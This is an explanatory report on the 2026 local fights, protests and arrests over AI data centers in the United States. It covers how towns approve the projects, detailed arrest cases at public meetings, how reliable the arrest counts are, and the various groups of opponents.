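# Protests and arrests over AI data centers in the United States in 2026

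## What AI data centers are and how a town comes to vote on one

By August 2026, protests against AI data centers had spread across the United States. Opponents gathered in 42 states on one Saturday in July, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States*. Wilkins (2026), in *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers*, counted at least 37 arrests from January to the start of August. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of adults said in March that they opposed a data center in their own area.

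Most of these disputes concern a single site. A company picks a piece of land, and a town council or county board then has to decide whether the company may build there.

### The building and what it needs

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) defines a data center as a building that houses and runs large computer systems, made up of servers, which do the computing, and data storage and network equipment. This definition also fits the many older buildings that hold websites and business records. According to Scott's *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (2026), cryptocurrency and cloud storage have added to the demand for data centers, so AI is not the only reason companies build them. An AI data center differs from the others in that its chips train AI models or process the queries people send to those models, according to Axios' *The data center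 era that's reshaping America* (2026).

Nobody has an exact count of American data centers. Axios puts the total at about 4,000. Wiseman (2026) cites a Pew Research Center estimate of more than 3,000 in operation and, as of April 2026, more than 1,500 in development. Much of the uncertainty comes from definitions, since the term can cover a few servers in a space the size of a closet. The protests are mostly about very large data centers, called hyperscale. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026), a policy institute in New York State, uses a definition of at least 5,000 servers. Axios counts 580 hyperscale centers.

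Data centers are usually measured in megawatts (MW), a unit of electric power, and a site's figure covers both its computers and their cooling equipment. A traditional data center uses 10 to 25 MW, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). A hyperscale AI center can exceed 100 MW, using as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. The largest one the agency knew to be under construction could use as much as 2 million households.

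The same ratio gives a rough idea of the size of the projects individual towns have considered. The New York proposals in the table below come from the Rockefeller Institute of Government. The Virginia one is from *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, a catalog of local fights by Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs. The Utah one is from *Minimal Viable Project Architecture* in Harvard Design Magazine.

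| Proposed site | Power | Land or buildings | Households using as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilion, New York | 200 MW | 250,000 square feet | 200,000 |
| Lysander, New York | 300 MW | 120-acre campus | 300,000 |
| Tonawanda, New York | 300 MW | 500,000 square feet | 300,000 |
| Powhatan County, Virginia | 300 MW | 1.5 million square feet | 300,000 |
| Massena, New York | 635 MW | three buildings, about 1.45 million square feet in all | 635,000 |
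| Box Elder County, Utah | 9,000 MW | about 60 buildings on 40,000 acres | 9 million |

The last column assumes that a site runs at full power all year and that a household draws one kilowatt on average. American homes draw somewhat more, so the same power would supply fewer of them than the column shows. At full capacity, the proposed Stratos Project in Utah would use twice as much electricity as the whole state does now.

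Floor area is a poor guide to a data center's electricity demand. The Tonawanda and Powhatan proposals would use the same amount of power, but one has three times the floor space. AI equipment also uses far more power in the same space than older equipment did. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and by 2027 one rack, about the size of a large refrigerator, could have the peak demand of 65 households.

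A developer therefore looks for a site with plenty of electricity nearby. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026) notes that data centers have generally bought their power from the local electric utility, though Wiseman describes some that run their own gas turbines and use little or no grid power. Backup power usually comes from diesel generators on the site, and the Massena proposal includes 316 of them. Data centers used only about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, but their share of a single utility's load can be much larger when one new customer asks for as much power as several hundred thousand homes use.

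Large data centers also take up land, often farmland. The campus proposed in Emporia, Kansas, would cover 1,000 acres of rural land, according to 404 Media's *Person Opposing Data Center Arrested for Clapping at City Meeting*.

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and many data centers use water to carry it away. The amount of water depends on the design and the climate. One proposed data center in the desert of Imperial County, California, could take 260 million gallons a year from the Colorado River, according to The Daily Signal, or roughly 700,000 gallons a day. Decisions about whether water is available rest mainly with local water authorities and the states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026).

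### From the land option to the final vote

Local authorities issue most of the permits a data center needs. Data Center Watch argues that this gives even a supportive White House limited control over local delays. The steps below are the usual path for a large project on land the town has set aside for another use, such as farming. Procedures differ from state to state, and the steps often overlap or happen in a different order.

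A developer often starts by taking an option on the land, a contract that gives it the right, but not the duty, to buy at an agreed price before a set date. This limits the developer's loss if the town rejects the project or the utility cannot supply the power. Because the contract is private, there is no hearing on it, and the neighbors may not know it exists.

The developer next talks with local officials about roads, water, power and taxes. These talks are frequently confidential, and some officials sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that stops them from revealing who is behind a project or what it involves. The developer has a commercial reason for secrecy, since landowners can ask for more once they know that a rich company is buying. Residents cannot speak at this stage, and many resent it afterwards. When Roytburg (2025) asked about the roots of the backlash for *A grassroots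 NIMBY revolt is turning voters in Republican strongholds*, Kerwin Olson, who runs an Indiana advocacy group called the Citizens Action Coalition, pointed to NDAs and closed-door negotiations. The identity of a data center's user can remain uncertain well into the public part of the process. When the planning commission of Culpeper County, Virginia, unanimously rejected a $12 billion project in June 2024, reports still named Google and Meta only as possible users.

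The project normally becomes public when the developer asks the local government to rezone the land, which means changing what may be built on it. In many places, a planning or zoning commission examines the application and makes a recommendation, and then the elected council or county board votes and is free to ignore that recommendation. In Fort Worth, Texas, the zoning commission narrowly voted against a $750 million campus in July 2024, but the city council approved the zoning two months later.

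Both bodies meet in public, and their meetings usually include a comment period in which residents can speak for a few minutes each. The limit was three minutes in Claremore, Oklahoma, according to 404 Media's *Man Opposing Data Center Arrested for Speaking Slightly Too Long*. Elected officials don't have to follow the comments, but they can see from them how many voters are angry. In May 2026, more than 350 people came to the Lysander town board's monthly meeting and spoke against the 300 MW proposal there. The board unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium, a temporary legal halt on new data centers.

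Some projects never reach a vote because the developer expects to lose and withdraws. In Matthews, North Carolina, a suburb of Charlotte, the developer took its proposal off the agenda after the mayor, John Higdon, warned that it would lose unanimously. The project would have funded half the city's budget. Higdon told Fortune (2026) that messages from residents ran "999 to one against".

Not every data center needs a rezoning. Where existing rules already allow one, the owner can build "by right", meaning without a discretionary vote by elected officials, and opponents lose their best opportunity to stop it. Urbano (2026), in *Data Centers*, reported that Prince William County, Virginia, moved to end by-right development of data centers in September 2026. A developer can also redraw a project to avoid a rezoning. The company DC Blox withdrew a plan near Richmond, Virginia, in November 2024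 after the county planning commission postponed it over concerns about noise and appearance. Three months later, the company announced a building a third of the size on a part of the same property that required no rezoning. The new building still needed approval of its site plan, the detailed drawing of where everything goes, but that review is much narrower than a decision on whether a data center belongs there at all.

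The developer also needs a contract with the electric utility, and may begin negotiating it long before the rezoning hearing. The two companies set the terms, though state regulators may have to approve them or the prices they are based on. A resident who wants to influence this step generally has to follow long, technical filings at a state utility commission. Olson said that people from all over Indiana had "buried" the Citizens Action Coalition in calls for help with utility filings and tax deals. Connecting to the grid can also delay a project. In June 2026, the Tonawanda application was on hold because of a backlog at the organization that runs New York's grid.

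Residents sometimes get another hearing when a data center needs new power lines and substations. In September 2024, the Fairfax County board in Virginia gave initial approval to a $165 million data center in the Bren Mar district, despite opposition from neighbors. The utility, Dominion Energy, still had to build a substation and transmission lines near homes, and residents could speak about that work at a public hearing in December.

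Many developers also ask for a tax abatement, an agreement in which the local government gives up part of the tax it would otherwise collect, usually for a period of years. Officials may negotiate the terms in private, but a public body commonly votes on the abatement and may approve it together with the project. When King George County, Virginia, approved Amazon's $6 billion project in December 2023, the company obtained an abatement and a performance agreement, which sets out what each side owes the other.

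The council or county board votes last, and the vote can be close. The board in Powhatan County approved its 300 MW project by 3 to 2. In other places, the decisive item looks minor on an agenda. The board in Imperial County voted 4 to 1 to merge several parcels into one lot for the proposed data center, ArcaMax reported. The dispute can continue after the final vote. Voters in King George elected a new board, which reopened the agreement with Amazon within months and then voted to reconsider the zoning of more than 500 acres. Opponents of the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County filed at least three lawsuits.

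So residents get to speak at a public meeting fairly late, after the developer has secured its land and sounded out the officials who will vote. Most of the arrests that reporters have described in detail took place at such meetings, including those in Claremore, Emporia and Imperial County, and in Hobart, Indiana.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- June 2023: In the first year that Data Center Watch covers, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recall two port officials who supported a data center.
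- November 2024: Voters in Warrenton, Virginia, remove every town council member who backed Amazon's project, according to Data Center Watch.
- April to June 2025: Opposition blocks or delays more investment in three months than in all the time since 2023, by the count in Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE*.
- November 2025: Anger over data centers helps Democrats win elections in Virginia and Georgia, Roytburg reports.
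- January to March 2026: Blocked and delayed projects reach a quarterly record of at least 75, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*.
- February 17, 2026: Police arrest a farmer at the Claremore council meeting, an event that 404 Media's *Bodycam Shows Moment Cops Arrested a Man for Speaking Too Long* later documents.
- April 24, 2026: Maine's governor vetoes the first statewide moratorium to pass a legislature, the Rockefeller Institute of Government notes.
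- June 2026: Seattle is now the largest American city with a moratorium, writes Engelfried (2026), in *The data center backlash that’s uniting America*.
- July 14, 2026: New York's governor orders the first statewide halt, as reported in States Newsroom's *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium* (2026).
- July 18, 2026: Opponents hold 142 protests on one day, by The Daily Signal's figure.
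- August 2026: The governor of Texas freezes new data centers, Axios reports.
- November 3, 2026: Midterm voters back tighter controls almost everywhere the question is on a local ballot, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*.
- December 2, 2026: A stricter New York bill is on its way to the governor, reports Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

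## Who was arrested, and for what

In early August 2026, Wilkins published a count of at least 37 arrests on the technology site Futurism. Tom's Hardware, another technology site, covered that count on August 4 in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (2026). On August 10, it published Martindale's *Over 70% of Americans oppose AI data centers* (2026), whose headline also included "Almost 40 arrested this year". That figure almost certainly comes from Wilkins's count rather than a separate one.

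### How Futurism counted

Wilkins describes the 37 arrests as "stemming from protests related to data centers". That phrase is broad enough to cover both a speaker whom police lead out of a council meeting and a protester at a construction site. It is much less clear whether it covers people accused of making threats.

Two April arrests in Imperial County, California, show the difficulty of counting protest arrests. Ismael Arvizu was arrested at a public meeting in the fight over the county's proposed data center, and any count of protest arrests ought to include him. Sheriff's deputies also arrested a 22-year-old near the El Centro library over threats he had allegedly posted on Facebook against a developer, according to MCAC's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats*. He faced a felony charge, but his arrest had no direct connection to a protest. Utah prosecutors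 brought a similar case in June, as KSL NewsRadio's *Threats over controversial northern Utah data center result in criminal charges* (2026) reports. Including or excluding a handful of such cases would noticeably change a total of 37.

The true number of arrests is probably higher, because the count depends on what reporters cover. A national site may never learn of an arrest in a county with no local newspaper. The count is of arrests, but Tom's Hardware reported it as a number of people. The two numbers differ if police arrested anyone more than once.

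Futurism also counted 12 cases in which police stepped in without arresting anyone. Wilkins says officers in these cases were keeping protesters or speakers from confronting civic leaders, and that the real number is likely much higher because such cases often go unreported. Tom's Hardware describes the same 12 more loosely, as confrontations between politicians and protesters that led to a call to the police. Its example is a Utah senator who slapped a phone out of a reporter's hand. Since the politician was the aggressor in that case, the 12 shouldn't be read as protesters who narrowly escaped arrest, or added to the 37.

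Tom's Hardware also claimed in its August 4 headline that most of the 37 had acted peacefully and broken only "petty rules". That may be true, but the article describes only three of the arrests, too few to establish what most of the 37 did. The three were a farmer who spoke too long, a teacher who clapped and a man who would not give his name. Such cases also get national attention because the offenses sound so small, while an arrest for blocking a gate would be less likely to make the news outside its own county. The cases below are the best documented and should not be taken as typical.

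### Claremore, Oklahoma

City leaders in Claremore, near Tulsa, called a meeting for February 17 to answer questions about Project Mustang, a data center that Beale Infrastructure wanted to build, and to correct what they considered false information about it, according to Tulsa Flyer (2026). The city council had no vote planned. More than 100 people came to Rogers State University, and each speaker had three minutes.

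One of those arrested was Darren Blanchard, a farmer from Mounds who had spoken at other data center meetings in the area. He accused the city manager, John Feary, of failing to comply with Oklahoma's Open Records Act, and he made allegations about a company connected to Beale. When Feary told him his time was up, Blanchard answered that he still had several seconds left because applause had interrupted him, and he kept talking, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center opponent draws support after arrest for “speaking too long”* (2026).

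Blanchard's overrun was short by every account. Tom's Hardware's *Oklahoma farmer arrested and jailed for trespassing*, which used the city's own video, reports that Feary stepped in after about 15 seconds. 404 Media's *Oklahoma Tells City It Can't Charge $17,125.44 for a Records Request* gives the whole overrun as 30 seconds. What happened next is harder to judge. When officers approached, Blanchard picked up his notes and calmly went with them to the front of the hall, where the officials were sitting. He appears to have handed the notes to a council member, and the police then handcuffed him.

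The police said that Blanchard had refused to follow the rules after his time ran out, and they booked him into the Rogers County Jail for trespassing. But the department also said, in a statement that Business News Orange County (2026) reproduced, that its officers are not responsible for enforcing the council's rules. 404 Media reports that the council ordered the arrest, which would mean that the officials decided Blanchard had to leave and the police treated his refusal as trespassing.

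Blanchard pleaded not guilty to trespassing, a municipal offense with a $200 penalty, in a courtroom packed with his supporters. He is contesting the charge on free speech grounds. His lawyers asked Claremore for the body camera footage of the arrest and for records of earlier disturbances at public meetings. Those records could help the defense if they show that the city let other people speak past their time limit or handled worse behavior without an arrest.

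The city asked for $17,125.44, more than 85 times the possible fine. Nearly all of it, $16,540.44, was for lawyers to review 2,800 records and black out private information. The other $585 was for 15 hours of a clerk's time. Claremore's lawyers argued that the request was "overly onerous" and probably meant to cost the city money and win public sympathy for Blanchard. His lawyers replied that they had narrowed the request, after which the estimate went up.

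The Oklahoma attorney general's office sided with Blanchard. Anthony Sykes, an assistant attorney general, wrote that state law allowed Claremore to charge only the direct costs of copying, and that the city could not charge for the search because it had never posted a fee schedule. He also rejected the privacy argument for the footage, since scores of people had attended the meeting and none could have expected privacy there. By September 2, the video was ready for collection and the city had promised the other records "soon". Blanchard was still fighting the trespassing charge.

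### Hobart, Indiana

In May, Pablo Payan, a 42-year-old maintenance manager, went to a public meeting in Hobart about Amazon's plan for a large data center. Speakers had to identify themselves for the record, a common requirement at such meetings. Payan refused, and police officers began to escort him out.

Payan says he then asked the officers why they were removing him, and that they responded by arresting him. He was charged with criminal trespass and disorderly conduct. He told the TV station Fox 32 that the police had wanted to prove a point and that others who tried to speak would face the same treatment. Wilkins quotes him as saying, "So I think it was a flex of power."

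Payan's refusal to give his name explains why he was removed, but doesn't by itself explain why he was arrested. Payan says a question he asked in the seconds between prompted the arrest. If he asked it while walking to the door, the arrest looks like retaliation, but if he stopped walking to argue, the officers had a more ordinary reason for it.

### Emporia, Kansas

Lux Claridge, a 37-year-old high school physics teacher, went to the Emporia city commission on July 22 with their spouse and brother to oppose the rezoning for the proposed 1,000-acre data center. Tom's Hardware reported that the commissioners had repeatedly warned the audience not to clap or otherwise react while someone was speaking. A video shows Claridge clapping five times after an opponent of the project finished a statement.

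A ban on reactions during a speech doesn't obviously cover applause at the end of one, though the commission had been warning people all evening and may well have meant both. In the video, a voice says "Ask him to leave", and someone then turns to the police chief. 404 Media reports that a commissioner gave the order. According to SAN's *High school teacher arrested at city meeting after clapping*, four officers surrounded Claridge, who said that they had a right to speak and then asked the officers to drag them out. The officers then dragged Claridge out.

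Claridge therefore chose to make the police use force, as many protesters do when they want a removal to be seen. This doesn't settle whether the commission should have ordered the removal. The Emporia police booked Claridge into the Lyon County Jail for interference with law enforcement and disorderly conduct. They said they wanted meetings to be safe and orderly while respecting everyone's right to take part. They refused to release the arrest report, saying that doing so could interfere with their investigation. The commission approved the data center 5 to 0 that night.

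Claridge spent about eight hours in custody before getting out on bail, and called the arrest "an inconvenience, really". The city dropped its case a month later (Gault, 2026, *Charges Dropped Against Person Who Clapped at a City Data Center Meeting*). The dismissal was "without prejudice", so prosecutors may bring the charges again (Tom's Hardware, *Kansas town drops charges against teacher who clapped during public hearings*). The city also passed the file to the county, leaving the decision on any new charges to prosecutors there.

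Claridge was removed for clapping and charged with interfering with the police, so "arrested for clapping" and "arrested for interfering with the police" are both fair descriptions. Supporters of an arrested person tend to use the first kind of description, and the police tend to use the second. In Claremore and Hobart, too, the trouble began over a rule of the meeting, but the trespassing charge was for being in the room after an official wanted the person out.

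### Utah County, Utah

Arrests continued after Futurism's count. On September 23, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described residents being arrested at public meetings as part of a growing national conflict. The best documented later case occurred at a Utah County Planning Commission meeting in Provo on October 20.

The Utah County Planning Commission was considering a new process for approving or rejecting data centers on unincorporated land, which lies outside any city. Dozens of opponents attended. The preceding agenda item took more than two hours, and one protester, Erika Gritton, suspected that the commissioners hoped people would get tired and go home, as she wrote in a letter to the editor of The Salt Lake Tribune, *Utah County Planning Commission hearing on data centers was a farce* (2026). A long agenda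 is weak evidence of such a plan, but the letter shows how little trust remained at the hearing.

Video shows Aspen Azalea, a 27-year-old protester, sitting in the meeting and talking with sheriff's deputies who want her to leave. Four deputies then come over to remove her. Two other people take hold of her, and the deputies move all three to the lobby, where Azalea ends up on the floor, repeating "I'm not doing anything," according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *A woman was arrested while protesting data centers* (2026).

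Azalea and the sheriff's office disagree about the violence. The Tribune wrote that deputies threw Azalea to the floor, and she says she suffered a concussion. *Questions arise after deputy removes protester from Utah County data center meeting* (Tavss, 2026) also reported her claim that she was injured when she hit the ground. The sheriff's office said that Azalea struck a deputy in the groin during the removal, and that she and the deputy later "went to the ground" as deputies were separating the group.

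The sheriff's press release is more definite than the deputy's sworn statement supporting the arrest. KSL's *Residents cited after physical altercation over data center discussion* quotes both. The press release says that Azalea struck the deputy. In the quoted part of the sworn statement, the deputy writes that he pulled her out of a row of chairs, that she seemed to go limp, and that he then felt "a sharp pain in my groin". A deliberate blow could have caused the pain, but so could an accidental knee or elbow as he pulled her. The difference matters because assault is by far the most serious accusation.

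Deputies booked Azalea into jail on suspicion of assaulting a peace officer, disrupting a meeting and interfering with an officer. Booking comes before prosecutors decide whether to file charges. The two people who had held on to her received citations and went free. KSL's headline mentions only residents who were "cited" and omits the arrest.

The county sheriff, Mike Smith, said that his deputies do not take sides on data centers and that the right to speak is not an unlimited right to disrupt a meeting. Smith's critics could accept most of that and still dispute whether a woman sitting in a chair was disrupting anything. That depends on what she did before the deputies approached her.

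### How large a number 37 is

Futurism found 37 arrests in seven months, or about five a month nationwide. Opponents held 142 protests on July 18 alone, so arrests are rare in this movement, even if Futurism missed half the cases.

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, found that 59 people were arrested or charged over 18 months of turmoil at school board meetings, in the disputes over masks, books and the teaching of race that followed the start of the pandemic. That is a little over three a month. The monthly figure for data centers is about 60% higher, but the two counts measure different things. ProPublica looked only at school board meetings, while Futurism included protests of every kind. ProPublica also included people whom prosecutors charged without an arrest, which makes its number larger. The United States has about 13,000 school districts, nearly all with a board that meets regularly,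 and far fewer places with a data center to argue about. Arrests per meeting may therefore be a good deal higher for data centers than they were for schools, though nobody has counted the meetings.

Arrest totals depend heavily on tactics. Blanchard, Payan, Claridge and Azalea had gone to official meetings, and the police arrested them one at a time. In November 2026, Dutch police detained hundreds of people in a single action at a Microsoft data center site, where a coalition called Stop Dirty Data Centers was demanding a halt to AI data center expansion. The protest turned violent, and the police seized break-in tools and items they suspected had been stolen from the construction site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*. One such action in the United States would have multiplied Futurism's total, even if Americans' views on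 data centers had not changed.

### Whether the protests intensified

Martindale's headline said that protests were intensifying "as more arrests are being made", but the total of 37 arrests by early August does not show this. Without a monthly breakdown, that total fits a steady five a month as well as a slow spring followed by a surge in July. The well-known cases (one each in February, April, May, July and October) are too few to reveal a trend.

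There is better evidence that the opposition grew. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in a Data Center Watch report published in June, according to Fortune (2026). Some of those groups may be older ones that trackers had missed, but that alone is unlikely to explain a doubling within months. The protests took place the next month, on July 18.

Online attention grew too. The Soufan Center (2026), a research organization that studies security threats, collected posts about data centers, mainly from X and Reddit, for the year to July 2026. It found a surge that began in April and left the usual level of discussion higher than before. Each new incident also set off much more secondary discussion than earlier ones had. An apparent rise in arrests may therefore partly reflect this attention, because the same arrest would have reached more people in July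 than in February, and a reporter compiling a list would have been more likely to find it. By October, an arrest could itself prompt a protest. The day after deputies took Azalea out of the meeting in Provo, demonstrators gathered in Salt Lake City to support her.

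## What the opponents want, and who they are

People who oppose the same data center often agree on little except that the council should reject it. Some would accept it on a different site. Others want Congress to halt data center construction nationwide until it passes new rules, and some object mainly to the AI that the data center will run. These differences hardly affect a joint petition, but they determine which concessions could end the dispute.

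### Rural neighbors

*Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026) reports that developers looking for huge tracts of land have moved deeper into rural America, uniting conservative ranchers and farmers with left-leaning environmental groups. Both groups worry about drought, the loss of farmland, and pollution where farmers grow food.

Elizabeth Bauer, an activist in Frederick County, Maryland, accepted Amazon's project there when construction began. She turned against it when it grew about 1,000 acres beyond the original plans, into green space and farmland. "I'm not okay with them taking prime farmland," she said in Kubersky's *US citizens are ramping up pressure on data centers* (2026). She also says dust and pollution from the site are making her neighbors' asthma worse.

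In southern New Mexico, where Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion complex called Project Jupiter, the main fear is that it will strain an already short water supply. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water rights lawyer and Republican candidate for the county commission, comes from a family of pecan farmers. She told Levy that farmers and ranchers fear for their water rights. In Virginia, which already has many data centers, people living near one complained of invasive noise, fumes and gas turbines, according to The Star's *Trump says China is driving anger at US data centres* (2026).

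Bauer says she is fine with data centers "in the right place", and she accepted the original site in her own county. Critics of such protests usually reply that the right place is always next to somebody else, which is unfair to her. Her position still has a weakness, because moving a data center also moves its noise and its demand for water. Some rural governments have gone much further than Bauer would. Independence County, Arkansas, halted data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply, although nobody had proposed a specific project, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

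### Conservative populists

Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, was an early leader of the Tea Party, the movement against high taxes and government overreach that began in 2009. She later helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. In Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*, she compares today's anger with that of 2009 and accuses politicians in Washington of "doing the bidding of big tech and big AI billionaires".

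Her argument is mostly about consent. A company far richer than the county where it wants to build settles the main terms with a few officials, and the people who will live beside the project find out afterwards. In *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, published on its website, Humans First objects to "backroom deals, NDAs, and shell companies". Many conservatives think subsidies make this worse, because taxpayers help pay for a project they never agreed to. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, has promised to end a state tax break for data centers that costs more than $1 billion a year.

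Humans First calls itself "pro-innovation" and opposes a national moratorium. It wants communities to have openness, a fair deal and protection for their local resources. Its website also defends the right of Americans to protect "their community and their state", yet Kremer and some other organizers told Reuters that they do not support moratoriums like New York's. These positions seem inconsistent, since a state could halt construction to protect itself. Perhaps the organizers want each town to be able to refuse a project but don't want a governor to block them all at once.

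### The protests of July 18

When Humans First announced its day of protest in June, it had rallies planned in at least 13 places in five states. The final number was 142 rallies in 42 states, according to the Reuters report that The Daily Signal published. Texas had the most, with 18, followed by Georgia with 11 and California with eight. The group said it mainly wanted to rally conservatives, but it welcomed anyone. Ivan DelSol, who leans left, helped lead the protest in Imperial County, California.

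A company could meet all of the organizers' demands and still build a data center. They asked for openness during development, protection of natural resources and health, community benefits such as well-paid union jobs, and a way to hold developers to their promises.

Nobody published a national count of the protesters. Chris Barron, who handled the group's press relations, said he was thrilled with the turnout, but local organizers said it was lower than expected in some rural areas and in big cities such as Atlanta. Reuters gave figures for three events: about a dozen people in Atlanta, about a dozen in Tyler, Texas, and around 50 in Imperial County, where it was over 100 degrees Fahrenheit. If those events were typical, the national total would be between 1,700 and 7,100. Three events are too few for a reliable estimate, and one large rally elsewhere would change it.

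For comparison, more than 350 people had come to the Lysander town board's meeting in May. Many more people may turn out to influence a decision about their own town than to join a national day of protest. Even the dozen people in Atlanta had come from smaller Georgia towns where companies are building the largest data centers. The 142 events therefore show how widely the opposition had spread, but not how many people would march.

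### Progressives and environmental justice groups

The main campaign for a national halt comes from the left. In *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), an open letter to Congress, the environmental group Food & Water Watch and its allies called the expansion of data centers "one of the biggest environmental and social threats of our generation" and blamed it for more fossil fuel pollution, strained water supplies and higher electricity prices. More than 230 organizations signed, according to *National Data Center Moratorium*, a copy of the letter from NYC-DSA Tech Action, a group within New York City's Democratic Socialists of America. A second letter in June 2026 had more than 520 signers, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The proposed halt narrowed from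 all new data centers in the first letter to only hyperscale ones in the second.

Most of these groups say they want a pause. Seth Gladstone of Food & Water Watch told Engelfried that the boom had come so quickly that the only adequate response was to "press the pause button". In the copy of the letter from New York, the signers ask for a moratorium until "adequate regulations" exist. But they could disagree for years about what counts as adequate, so the pause might last a long time.

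AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues that the halt should be national because a town that refuses a data center may send it next door. After one project met resistance in Memphis, Tennessee, the developer moved it across the state line, where it affected the same people's air and water. A new data center can also raise electricity bills for all of a utility's customers, including those in towns that had no vote on it. This is a serious objection to leaving the decision to local consent, as Humans First would. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota, but the city had no power to stop the Hermantown project.

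Environmental justice groups campaign to keep polluting industry out of poor and minority neighborhoods. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces much of the current fight to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility and the lack of public oversight. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, says that companies are choosing "marginalized and predominantly Black communities". These activists want protection from pollution, but they also want a real say in whether a facility gets built at all, which is very close to what Kremer's rural conservatives want.

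### People who oppose AI itself

Some opponents are concerned mainly about the AI that data centers run. Action Network's *We the People* (2026), a call to an April rally in Washington, said data centers were becoming "a second government of the United States" through the power of their owners. It warned of surveillance, deportations and killer drones. Eva Cardona, a first-time activist who organized the July protest in Tyler, said the rapid growth of "unregulated AI" had alarmed her. These fears aren't limited to one party. Humans First's website lists dangers including job loss, mass surveillance and "existential risk", which usually means the possibility that AI will destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future.

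Opponents of AI have a practical reason to focus on data centers. Their local council may well have a vote on the building where a company trains its models, even though residents have no vote on which models it trains. Humans First makes this connection when it says companies are training these systems in places that communities never agreed to host.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a moratorium bill in Congress, based partly on the threat from AI. *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* (Omaar, 2026) argues that they chose a moratorium first and then gathered enough different fears to win support for it. Omaar, who works at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, adds that a halt in construction doesn't logically follow from any of these fears. People often support one measure for different reasons, and there is nothing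 dishonest about that, but the mix Omaar describes does make negotiation harder. Quieter fans and cheaper electricity wouldn't reassure someone who fears the AI, and that person might accept a noisy data center if the government tightly controlled the models. Kremer herself led a letter from conservatives in May that called for strict vetting of AI.

### How many groups there are, and where their members live

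Data Center Watch counted at least 188 opposition groups in an early tally that S&P Global reported. The count had reached 833 by the end of March 2026 (Data Center Watch, 2026). It rose only to 843 in the second quarter, and Hawaii was the only state without a group, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The tracker's lead analyst, Miquel Vila, said new groups were still emerging. If so, others may have dissolved or dropped off the list, perhaps because their fight was over.

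The count doesn't measure membership, so a group could be a dozen neighbors with a Facebook page. Not all opponents live near a data center. In Seattle, local activist groups held public discussions in the fall of 2025, before any company had announced a large project in the city. At first they hoped to help towns in Central Washington that already faced proposals. A Change.org petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter, and people anywhere could sign it.

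According to a global advisory firm's report cited in Fortune (2026), only 8% of Americans who oppose data centers live near one. Kubersky writes that almost 40% of Americans live within five miles of at least one. Both figures could be right if many people don't consider five miles near, or have never noticed the older and smaller data centers around them. The 8% figure could also be low if many opponents are trying to stop data centers that haven't been built yet.

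### Secrecy

A council member who has signed an NDA may know how much water a project needs but be unable to tell a farmer who asks. This harm is hard to trace in a particular case, partly because the agreement itself can be confidential. Kubersky writes that many tech companies have insisted on NDAs with local governments, but doesn't name anyone who signed one for the Amazon project in Frederick County. That project still illustrates how little residents can change once officials and a company have settled a plan. Bauer and her allies collected enough signatures to propose a referendum on the county's ordinance, but Maryland's supreme court blocked it. The county did pause new data center construction for a time. That left the next county election, after which a new council could "overturn this map completely", as Bauer put it. She said the campaign was meant "to give people a voice", not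 to fight data centers.

Residents can also be left out without any NDA. In New Mexico, the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, says the state ignored its own rules on notifying the public before approving a well permit for Project Jupiter. In Box Elder County, Utah, five residents are suing over the Stratos Project, saying they were not adequately consulted. After a local planning council approved that project, opponents won a concession from the developer, Kevin O'Leary, who agreed to shrink it to a quarter of its original size. He did so only after the president of the state senate raised concerns.

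In March 2026, Microsoft stopped using NDAs with local governments for its data center projects, saying it wanted to build more trust with its neighbors. Officials who deal with Microsoft should now find it easier to answer questions. But the decision doesn't bind competitors, and Microsoft's land options can still be secret. Some states have begun to restrict NDAs by law.

### The claim that China is behind it

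On September 10, the Fox News host Laura Ingraham asked President Trump why communities oppose data centers. He replied that "a lot of people say that it's a China PR thing", according to *PolitiFact fact-checks Trump's UN claims, China data center influence theory* (2026). His interior secretary, Doug Burgum, had already blamed "foreign-sourced dark money". Industry groups made a similar accusation in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), citing social media messages they believed came from bots.

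Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee said there was "strong evidence" that campaigns linked to China were partly fueling the opposition, as Ewan Scott reported in *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers* (2026). But at about the same time, the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, wrote to the FBI director and two of Trump's technology advisers asking for a briefing on whether the government saw any such evidence.

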